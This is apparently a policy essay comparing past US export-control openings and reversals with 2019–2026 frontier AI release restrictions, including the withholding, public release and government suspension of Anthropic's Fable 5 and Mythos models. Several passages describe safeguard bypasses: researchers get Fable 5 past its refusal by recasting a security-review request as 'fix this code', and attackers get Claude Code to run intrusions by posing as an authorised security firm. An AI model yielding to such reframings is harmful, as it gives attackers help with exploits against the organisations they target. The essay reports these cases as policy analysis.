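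### Conditions that openings and reversals shared

Foreign suppliers offered something comparable in every opening, but they also did in both reversals. European companies were selling communications satellites when Congress tightened the American rules, and the reactor India used to make its bomb material came from Canada. Officials called foreign availability decisive only for imagery, where the 2020 licensing rule and the new limit on pictures of Israel both depended on what foreign firms were selling.

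American law has long required officials to consider foreign availability, but this has led them to lift few controls. GAO, Congress's auditor, reported in 1988 that the Commerce Department had begun 35 formal assessments by July 1987 and finished nine. Two led to the removal of a control, one on saws for cutting silicon wafers and the other on a type of infrared detector. In three more, Commerce decided that the product had never needed a licence, and in four it found no foreign equivalent. The nine assessments took 16 months on average, rather than the 90 days envisaged in the law. The Defense Department often disputed findings that a foreign product was available but had never disputed the opposite finding.

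Even after a successful claim, the president could keep a control on security grounds for up to 18 months while trying to persuade foreign governments to restrict their own suppliers. If the talks failed, the government had to drop the licence requirement. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) kept the same principle and also let officials review a finding if the foreign supply later disappeared. The imagery rule of 2020 is more generous to companies, because a satellite that has moved to a looser tier stays there.

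Foreign availability depends on whether other governments will allow sales as well as whether their companies can make the product. After India's nuclear test, the nuclear supplier countries agreed to hold back exports of enrichment and reprocessing plants, which removed much of the foreign competition that might have undermined American restrictions. No such agreement lasted for encryption, and none covered imaging satellites.

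A later government can change course, as happened more recently with chipmaking equipment. In July 2014 a trade association told the Bureau of Industry and Security that China already had plasma etching equipment, which cuts fine patterns into chips (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2015). By May 2015 the bureau had accepted the claim and made such equipment eligible for a licence exception. In October 2022 it imposed new controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China to slow the country's military modernisation (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023).

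All six cases also had paying users and organised supporters. The satellite makers still lost in 1998, even though the Commerce Department supported them and the president thought returning satellites to the Munitions List was unnecessary.

In every opening the state kept something for itself, which sometimes helped persuade the security agencies to agree. At the White House briefing on encryption in September 1999, a reporter asked why sales to foreign governments would still need licences, and John Hamre, the deputy defense secretary, replied, "Because we insisted on it." The United States also kept its weapons secrets when it shared reactors, but this did not prevent a reversal.

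### Conditions that varied

The openings that lasted differed most clearly from the two that were reversed in the safeguards that replaced the old restrictions. The armed forces tested regional jamming before they gave up the deliberate GPS error. The 1994 policy on sharp satellite images came with shutter control, which let the government restrict imaging. The Pentagon moved its own operations to a separate network years before businesses joined the Internet. The safeguards were weaker in the two reversals. The Commerce Department let some satellite launches go ahead without military monitors, and India's reactor operated under a promise of peaceful use, without international inspectors.

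Hindsight makes this contrast look sharper than it was. Officials in the 1950s regarded India's promise as a safeguard, and it looks inadequate now because India exploded a nuclear device. Shutter control has never had a comparable test. The evidence is strongest for jamming, because the armed forces had tested it before anyone made the decision.

Workarounds were common, but customers could not restore the detail removed from satellite images. A workaround also did not guarantee an opening. The American controls lasted another 12 years after a French company began advertising satellites without American parts in 2002.

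Officials sometimes opened a technology even though they expected harm. Intelligence agencies thought that ending the GPS error would have little effect on security, which made that decision easier. But Attorney General Janet Reno told the 1999 briefing that the new encryption policy meant "more terrorists and criminals will use encryption". The administration went ahead because it also wanted to protect privacy, online commerce and the government's own systems.

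Deadlines affected the timing of openings more than the outcome. In September 1998 the White House promised to review its encryption policy in a year, and it announced a new policy exactly a year later. GPS had a target date, and most of the temporary conditions on imaging satellites lapsed on schedule, but no law required anyone to open the ARPANET. A duty to review can also lead to an opening that a government regrets, as it did with communications satellites, which began to leave the Munitions List because of a presidential order to move dual-use items off it.

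Whether a technology stayed open did not depend on how easily a step could be undone. The GPS error stayed off even while controllers could still have restored it, and Congress tightened the satellite rules although it could not take back what China had learned.

### High-performance computers as a further check

The United States loosened its limits on exporting high-performance computers during the same decade. Weapons designers can use these machines to simulate nuclear explosions, particularly if they have data from real tests. Officials rated each computer in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and required a licence to export any computer rated above a threshold.

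McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, trace how fast the threshold rose. It was 195 MTOPS in 1992 and 1,500 in 1994. From January 1996 it varied by country, and civilian buyers in places that worried officials, including Russia, China, India and Pakistan, could have machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence. By March 2002 the limit for those countries was 190,000:

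190,000 ÷ 7,000 ≈ 27, or about 4.8 doublings in 73 months.

The limit therefore doubled about every 15 months. Most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so under the 1996 rule many ordinary office machines would have needed an export licence for China.

The officials who raised the limit in 1996 had little proof that technology had already overtaken it. They relied on a Stanford University study, commissioned by the Commerce and Defense Departments, which concluded that computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be so widespread by 1997 that no government could control them. The study assumed that a model became uncontrollable after about two years on the open market, because buyers replaced their old machines and the makers lost track of them.

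GAO examined that reasoning in 1998 and found no empirical evidence for it. Subsidiaries of American companies dominated the foreign market and had to obey American rules, and Japan, Germany and Britain had similar controls. GAO concluded that Russia, China and the other countries of concern could not readily get machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. Later GAO testimony, published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2000), added that officials had relaxed the controls based on manufacturers' forecasts of their next mass-produced chips rather than actual sales.

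The government also had not worked out what harm the sales might do. The Defense Department made no threat assessment in 1996 because nobody had asked it for one. The Energy Department finished a study in June 1998, two and a half years after the change, and found that China's nuclear programme could benefit most from such computers, especially if a treaty banned all nuclear tests. By then, 17 American machines had illegally reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

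By the end of the decade, linking many cheap computers into a cluster that worked on one problem was a good workaround. In December 2000 GAO reported that clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit then set for Russia and China. A research centre in India had one. Clusters were harder to run than to build, because without a manufacturer's software the operators had to schedule hundreds of separate jobs by hand. Even so, GAO judged that controlling single machines no longer worked, and it urged the Pentagon to decide what countermeasures it needed.

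Congress had tried to slow the process. A law passed in late 1997 required the president to justify each increase in a written report covering foreign supply, every significant military use and the effect on American security. GAO found the two reports from 2000 inadequate, partly because they discussed only some of the military uses, but the limits rose anyway. In January 2001 President Clinton said he favoured ending the controls and kept them only because the law required it. In 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing that law.

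The computer case therefore weakens the claim that safeguards are necessary before a technology is opened. The government raised the limits without a replacement for them, with little evidence of unrestricted foreign supply and no estimate of the harm. The American controls of October 2022 also cover supercomputing in China, but they came two decades later and concern far more powerful machines, so they are weak evidence that the decisions of the 1990s were premature.

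### Did innovation outrun the rules?

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the encryption decision and asked how anyone could have stopped software from spreading over the Internet. The case that governments lifted restrictions because the technology was already available elsewhere is stronger for satellite imagery than for encryption. The United States dropped its 10-metre limit on image resolution after French and Soviet pictures had reached or passed it, and it let American companies sell images sharper than half a metre after a French satellite had matched what they already sold.

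GPS resists the explanation, because the deliberate error stayed on for five years after differential correction had defeated it.

The Cold War is a larger counterexample. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of COCOM, the Western committee that restricted sales to the Soviet bloc, describes four decades of smuggling, spying and shipment through third countries. Governments seldom responded by dropping the controls. In 1987 American analysts learned that a Japanese and a Norwegian firm had sold the Soviet Union machinery for making quieter submarine propellers. Frustrated by weak enforcement, the United States extended its own controls to companies in allied countries. The list of restricted technologies also tended to grow, as officials moved from controlling finished products to controlling the knowledge of how to make them.

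A leak can thus be used to argue for a tighter rule as easily as for a looser one. The outcome seems to depend on whether officials still believe that enforcement could work. A government could prosecute a machine-tool company but could not recall PGP from the Internet.

### Did the state wait until it had another protection?

GPS best supports this view. At the White House briefing in May 2000, a reporter asked whether officials had hurried because the administration was about to leave office. The Pentagon's Arthur Money answered that only the ability to deny GPS to an enemy had mattered.

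Encryption fits this pattern badly, because the security agencies accepted a research programme in place of a finished safeguard. The administration had spent years promoting key escrow as a replacement, without success. Hamre told reporters in 1999 that the Defense Department had written the first draft of the new policy, but also that the department would "have to develop new tools" to live with it.

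Hamre also gave a reason unrelated to intercepting messages. The Pentagon was the country's largest single user of computer networks and needed strong encryption itself. He also thought the old rules were themselves a risk, because they set different limits for different countries, industries and key lengths, and people made mistakes applying them. A security agency may therefore support an opening because the restriction is damaging its own security, even if it has no replacement for the restriction.

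### Did organised commercial interests win?

Encryption is the strongest case of corporate pressure. In March 1998 more than 100 companies and organisations formed Americans for Computer Privacy to campaign against the export limits. According to the Congressional Research Service, its members ranged from Microsoft and America Online to the National Rifle Association. CIOL, a technology news site, argued that industry lobbying had begun to hurt the Democrats' hopes for the 2000 election. Hamre flatly denied that corporate pressure was behind the change. His denial is weak evidence, since no official would want to admit to giving in to such pressure, but lobbying alone does not easily explain the Pentagon's support.

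Communications satellites are the clearest counterexample to this explanation, and GPS gives it little support. *A Policy Direction for the Global Positioning System* (Pace, Frost and colleagues, 1995), a summary of RAND's GPS study, put the civil market at about three times the size of the military one and projected that the ratio would reach eight to one by the end of the decade. Civil users were already a powerful constituency, yet they waited five years.

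Meijer, who drew on 170 interviews for a study of American export policy towards China, suggests that commercial and security arguments came together as the United States lost its capacity to control the spread of defence-related technology. A growing coalition concluded that simpler controls would preserve the country's military lead by keeping its industry strong. Companies then had less need to overcome opposition from the security agencies, because some officials there already agreed with them. This fits Hamre's position in 1999 and the Pentagon's in 2012, when it recommended looser rules for commercial satellites.

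The three explanations are more compatible than their supporters imply. New technology makes a restriction less effective, so companies can make a stronger case against it to officials who are already losing confidence in it. The jamming tests then determined when GPS was opened, and the threat of a bill in Congress probably determined when encryption was.

### How far six cases can settle the matter

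A fourth explanation is that governments loosen controls when they feel safer, as the United States did after the Cold War. The two reversals followed alarms over India's test and Chinese missiles. *Hard Then, Harder Now* finds the same pattern inside COCOM, where American officials pressed for wider controls after the outbreak of the Korean War and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. A falling threat cannot explain everything, since the 10-metre imagery limit ended in January 1988, before the Cold War did, and civilian scientists were exchanging mail with ARPANET users even earlier. But a falling threat may have made every other condition easier to meet.

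Six cases are too few to separate that influence from the rest. Eight conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 256 ways, and the six cases plus computers cover at most seven. Many of the entries are also matters of judgement. Someone who counted the encryption reviews as a full safeguard, or who didn't consider GLONASS a real substitute for GPS, would get a different pattern from the same history.

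The conditions also influenced one another. Differential GPS gave the Pentagon a reason to develop jamming. Foreign encryption products gave American companies their best argument in Congress. Removing one condition would have changed others, so how often a condition appears does not show how much it mattered.

Other countries would provide a partly independent test. France sold sharp satellite pictures before the United States did, and it gave up its own strict encryption rules in 1999 for reasons that did not all come from the United States. It would also help to find a technology with a proven safeguard and no commercial customers, because none of the cases shows whether a government would bother to open a technology that no company wanted to sell. Computers had eager customers and no safeguard, nearly the opposite case, and the U.S. government loosened its limits on them anyway.

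## Frontier AI models restricted and then released, 2019 to 2026

In February 2019 the American company OpenAI withheld a language model from the public because it feared misuse, and that November it published the full model, with no government involved. In April 2026 its rival Anthropic withheld a far more capable model, and two months later it released a version with limits on risky uses. Three days later, a government order led Anthropic to take that version offline for most of June.

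### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI's GPT-2 predicted the next word of a text and could continue a prompt for several plausible paragraphs. OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, so on 14 February 2019 it published only a small version, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 5 November. OpenAI called this a staged release and said it gave researchers time to study each version before the next.

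In November OpenAI reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its research partners had found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, and its own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output, which OpenAI thought too low to rely on alone. The restriction had already become much less effective in August, when two students at Brown University published their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. The lack of strong evidence of misuse over those nine months could mean that the delay helped, or that the model was never very dangerous.

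GPT-2 looks weak by today's standards. Its text often drifted off topic within a page, and it could not reliably follow instructions. In 2024 the programmer Andrej Karpathy trained a model of about the same size in a day for $672.

GPT-2 became an open-weight model when OpenAI published its parameters, or weights. Anyone could then run a copy, and nobody could recall it. The models at issue in 2026 are hosted, which means that users reach them over the Internet, while the developer keeps the weights and can cut off access.

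### Mythos Preview and its selected users

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), within a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious software flaws unknown to the developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The model also combined several flaws in the core of Linux to give an ordinary user complete control of a computer.

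Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. By early June these first users had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical. On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, for a total of about 200. Many of the new members supplied power, water, healthcare or communications.

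Anthropic expected other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, which put a rough limit on the head start, and thought some might release them without safeguards. It also found that repairing flaws had become slower than finding them, since people had to confirm each one, tell the software's maker and distribute a fix. A head start of months may therefore be too short, however many flaws the model finds.

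Anthropic also said in the 2 June announcement that a general release would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, anyone else had yet developed. One week later, it said its safeguards were strong enough.

### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on the day Anthropic expanded its programme. The order gave agencies 60 days to set up a pre-release review of models.

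1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners.

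Taking part is voluntary, and the order states that its review section does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing AI models. A rejected draft from May would have given the government 90 days of access, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order does not specify when the public should get a covered model or what test the model must pass first.

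### The public release of Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic launched two products built on the same model. It released Fable 5 to the public with cybersecurity safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, with those safeguards lifted, to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview.

Fable 5's main safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that check what users ask and what the model produces. An older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, replied instead when the classifiers detected a request about hacking or most topics in biology and chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy Fable 5 by collecting its answers (distillation). Users were told when this happened. Anthropic reported that it happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

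The classifiers blocked many harmless requests, which Anthropic accepted so that it could release the model sooner. It also kept business customers' traffic for 30 days to look for attacks. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of harmful tasks, and did not find one. But Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

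This partial opening made most of the model's general ability public but kept its hacking skills restricted to selected users. Anthropic believed it now had a replacement safeguard, not that the model was less dangerous than it had thought in April. It had doubled the number of staff working on the safeguards in the month before launch. The statement of 2 June makes its confidence in them look sudden, though Anthropic may have been unwilling to announce them before it had finished testing.

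### The directive of 12 June

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way past one of the limits. Its researchers gave Fable 5 open-source programs with known flaws, and new code in which they had planted flaws, and asked it to review them for security problems, according to CEPA, a think tank. When Fable 5 refused, the researchers asked it to "fix this code" instead. It then identified several flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

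Only unnamed sources have described how the finding reached the White House. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a call about something else and then told the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy reportedly stressed that he was worried about every company's frontier models. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

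At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a written order from the US government to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. Its other models stayed available. Although the order formally applied only to foreigners, it led to Americans being cut off too, more completely than they ever were under the encryption limits.

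### The government's reasons

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the fullest public defence of the order. In a post the next day, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks presented this as his belief, based on conversations with people inside and outside government. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the government had turned to export controls only as a "last resort", after hours of pleading with Anthropic to cooperate. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, repeated the official's account.

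The two sides also disagreed about whether Amodei had been reachable. An official told Fox Business that the company had said Amodei was at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat and said executives had been in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the order before a House committee in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, adding that it rested on the government's evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order and said the law did not require such a review.

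Other reported motives are harder to check. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed person who said officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak.

According to Herrera and Nolan, the Washington Post reported that officials had approved a list of 111 more organisations for Mythos and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Other reports identified the company as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. The Post also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If that is right, Amazon's finding gave officials an opportunity to impose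 controls that some of them already wanted.

Anthropic was also suing the Pentagon. The company had refused to let the armed forces use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the administration had labelled it a supply-chain risk. Sacks denied that this dispute had influenced the order.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic argued on 12 June that the bypass was narrow, that other public models could find the same flaws, and that no developer could make a model impossible to jailbreak. It said companies would have to stop releasing new models if one narrow bypass were enough to justify a recall.

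Anthropic gave more evidence on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), after reviewing Amazon's report with Amazon and the government. Less capable models had found the same flaws. Every model tested, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also write the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but anyone with the report could repeat them on the models that were still available.

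Sacks and Anthropic judged the bypass by different standards. Sacks considered any way around the guardrails serious because he saw them as what separated a consumer product from a cyberweapon. Anthropic considered a bypass serious only if it gave an attacker something new. It had set the classifiers to block many harmless requests, so some bypasses would produce only harmless answers.

An official told Axios that other companies' models were not a security threat because they fell below the level Mythos had set. This would answer Anthropic's argument if the bypass had unlocked skills at that level, but nothing made public suggests that it did. Officials could still reasonably fear that a small gap in the safeguards would lead someone to a bigger one, but that was a stronger reason to fix the gap quickly than to remove Mythos 5 from the vetted organisations using it for defence.

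### The security experts' letter

On 14 June Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, and other specialists published an open letter asking the government to lift the order. More than 40 people had signed by that evening, and SC Media, a security news site, later counted 126. The signatories included security chiefs and executives from Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, and the NSA's former chief responsible AI officer.

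The letter called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. It said GPT-5.5, older Claude models and Kimi could do what had alarmed officials, and that open-weight Chinese models were only months behind the best American ones. On this view, the order took a tool away from defenders while attackers could still use other models. The signers wanted rules based on scientific evidence, made through a democratic process and no more restrictive than safety required.

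In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos said that Fable 5 could produce a "proof of concept", code showing that a flaw is real. Defenders need this code to understand what to fix, but attackers can also build on it. Stamos said that only the Mythos models could turn a proof of concept into a complete attack without human help.

Some critics of the order disliked the letter too. Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist, accused some signers of playing down abilities they had earlier described as a threat. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, thought the letter contradicted itself, and noted that most defenders would have no access to Mythos even if the government lifted the order. This limits what the letter could achieve, because lifting the order would return Fable 5 to everyone, but Fable 5 was designed to refuse much of the security work that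 the signers wanted defenders to do.

### The legal objections

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The law firm Mayer Brown's note *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the step unprecedented because it controlled access to the models as well as the models themselves.

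Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two legal authorities that Commerce cited for the order. The first is a rule on military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. The order, however, applied to foreign nationals from every country and did not specify which military-intelligence use it was meant to prevent. The second is a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

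The essay's main objection is that answering a question may not be an export. For foreigners inside the United States, the deemed-export rule applies only when technology or source code is "released" to them. A Fable 5 user sees the model's answers but not its weights or code. In 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

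Commerce could reply that a rival can copy a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers. The essay compares this to compiled software, which the deemed-export rule excludes even though a skilled programmer can, with much work, turn it back into something like source code. The possibility of copying alone is therefore probably not enough. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another basis, that some answers could themselves be controlled technology if they contained information needed to make a controlled item. But the order covered the models as a whole and named no such answers.

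Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground" and relied on powers not designed for AI systems open to the public. The reporters also question whether it would survive a First Amendment challenge, since earlier rulings, such as those on encryption, treated published code as speech. The company Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June.

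Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress sent the Commerce Department 12 questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), with answers requested by 26 June. They asked whether the department had followed the public-notice process in the law on emerging technologies, whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and what would persuade it to lift the order.

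### How the two models came back

On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, let approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, along with Anthropic's foreign employees. The list of organisations covered major American firms and government agencies, according to Tech Policy Press. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed blocked.

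Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, even though the bypass Amazon had found was in Fable 5. The government relied on choosing who could use Mythos 5, but it had to rely on the classifiers for Fable 5 because anyone could use it.

Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. It was still working with the government to restore access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, including those abroad.

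By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, at the cost of stopping more harmless requests from programmers. A figure like that is less reassuring against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

Real attempts are not independent, though, and repeated ones are easier to notice. Anthropic also said that what still got through was not detailed enough to help an attacker.

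The company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, fast warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The draft asks four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take a user beyond what existing tools can do?
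- For how many kinds of attack does it work?
- How much skill and effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily can other people find it?

Amazon's technique would probably score low on the first question and high on the last, since the request was simple. The proposal would require a company to start deploying countermeasures immediately only for the most severe jailbreaks.

Nobody outside the talks can tell which concession mattered most. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick cited both the safeguards and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". The new classifier addressed the stated complaint. But Anthropic says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the technical risk had changed little, and the promises about future releases probably mattered a good deal.

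### Who has access at the end of 2026

Anthropic has kept the division it made in June. On 1 September it released Fable 5.1 to the public and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In November it introduced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

The group of selected users has become easier to join. At first, Anthropic chose its partners in consultation with the government. Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply to a three-level programme that offers advanced hacking abilities and classifiers that block less. The first partners moved to the Specialized Access level. The programme widens access but does not open the technology to the public, because applicants still have to qualify.

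OpenAI uses a similar arrangement. Axios reported that by June OpenAI was giving only vetted researchers, government partners and companies unrestricted access to its models' hacking abilities. That month, OpenAI also limited the release of its most advanced model because of White House concerns about hacking. It said the government reviews it had gone through were not sustainable.

The government has also kept the power it used in June. Kessler told the House committee in July that he expected more rules on frontier models and cited the executive order as the current framework. When he was asked what would make the next company cooperate, he said companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The review is formally voluntary, but a company that skips it risks receiving a letter like the one Anthropic received.

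### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) and computing clusters. As AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the commerce ministry said most AI technology could still be exported freely and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

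The Chinese draft defines exports more narrowly than the American order does. It would require permission to deploy a restricted model on computers abroad, but not to offer access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Foreigners could still send questions to a restricted model in China, whereas the June order stopped them from doing so with Fable 5. China's definition is closer to the one favored by legal critics of the American order.

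The draft also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or research papers. This is realistic because no government can recall weights that people around the world have downloaded. Future open-source exports would need a licence under a simplified procedure, so Beijing could slow or stop the release of a new open-weight model. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

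## Whether the same conditions hold for advanced AI

Frontier AI meets two of the conditions that the earlier openings shared. Rival suppliers publish comparable models within months, and developers want to sell access. But no safeguard for AI is as well tested as GPS jamming, and one person could do far more harm with a capable model than with an accurate GPS receiver. A very capable model might also help its holder stop others from getting one, which accurate GPS and strong encryption could not do.

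### How far behind other suppliers are

The most important rivals to the hosted American models are open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched each open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier.

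Using its own index, the research group Epoch AI found that open-weight models were an average of four months behind the frontier between January and May 2026, up from its estimate of three months in October 2025. Two government bodies have tested hacking ability in particular. Britain's AI Security Institute published its results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and CAISI, its American counterpart, assessed the Chinese model GLM-5.2. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports Epoch's later measurement of the hacking skills of GLM-5.2's successor.

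| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo (United States) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average of the leaders | 4 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 (China) | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 (China) | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 (China) | 4 to 7 months |
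| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 (China) | 6 to 7 months |

These figures may make open-weight models look closer to the leading models than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Raschka also cautions that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. Even so, foreign suppliers are catching up much faster than they did with satellite images. A French satellite took about four years to match what GeoEye-1's owner could sell.

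Another test in American export law is whether foreign supply is large enough to make a control ineffective. China is weaker on this test. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July, because it lacked the computers to serve them. But once a company publishes a model's weights, customers can run the model on computers elsewhere, including American ones.

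If AI progress speeds up, the same lag in months will leave the public with models much further behind those of approved users. The four-month lag Epoch found amounted to 8 points on its index. If progress doubled in speed, four months would amount to 16 points, though a particular dangerous ability would take no longer to reach everyone. Officials who want to keep one ability scarce should therefore watch the lag in months, while those who worry about the power of whoever has the best model should watch the gap in ability.

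### Copying a model from its answers

Distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's answers, resembles differential GPS in that neither requires inside knowledge of the restricted system. But differential GPS recovered all the accuracy that the deliberate error removed, while a distilled model usually has only part of the original's ability. The company also still needs a good model to start from and the computers to train it.

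Training costs offer a rough idea of how much followers save. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-5, while Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5, released less than six months later:

(6.6 × 10²⁵) ÷ (5.8 × 10²⁴) ≈ 11.

Moonshot came within 2 points of GPT-5's score of 150 with about an eleventh of the computing. Epoch calls its estimate of GPT-5's computing speculative, and the difference could come from better training methods, published research or distillation.

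Running a copy can also be cheap. AISI tested models on a simulated attack on a company's network that it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. At advertised prices, a long attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $46 with GLM-5.2, which got equally far. A long attempt with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19, but that model did worse. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year.

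A developer can make distillation harder by limiting who sees its model's answers. Porteous and Kaplan compare Fable 5 to the degraded GPS signal, because any user who gets past the safeguards can still reach the underlying ability. A model that only a few vetted organisations can use is more like the encrypted military code, although someone could still steal its weights.

### Customer checks compared with jamming

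Porteous and Kaplan hope that AI companies can eventually replace broad restrictions with targeted ones, as the Pentagon did when it learned to jam GPS in a single region. Companies would check their customers' identities, refuse service to identified attackers and monitor how people used their models. In July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government for the means to deliberately slow the whole field. Porteous and Kaplan think such a general limit may be useful for a time, but they expect targeted denial to last longer.

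The comparison with jamming is imperfect because an army can jam every receiver in an area without knowing who owns it, whereas a customer check works only if the company recognises the customer. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that attackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations. Michael Aaron Cody recounts in an essay for Foreign Policy In Focus that the attackers got past the safeguards by posing as a reputable security firm doing authorised tests. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation, and a few of the attacks succeeded.

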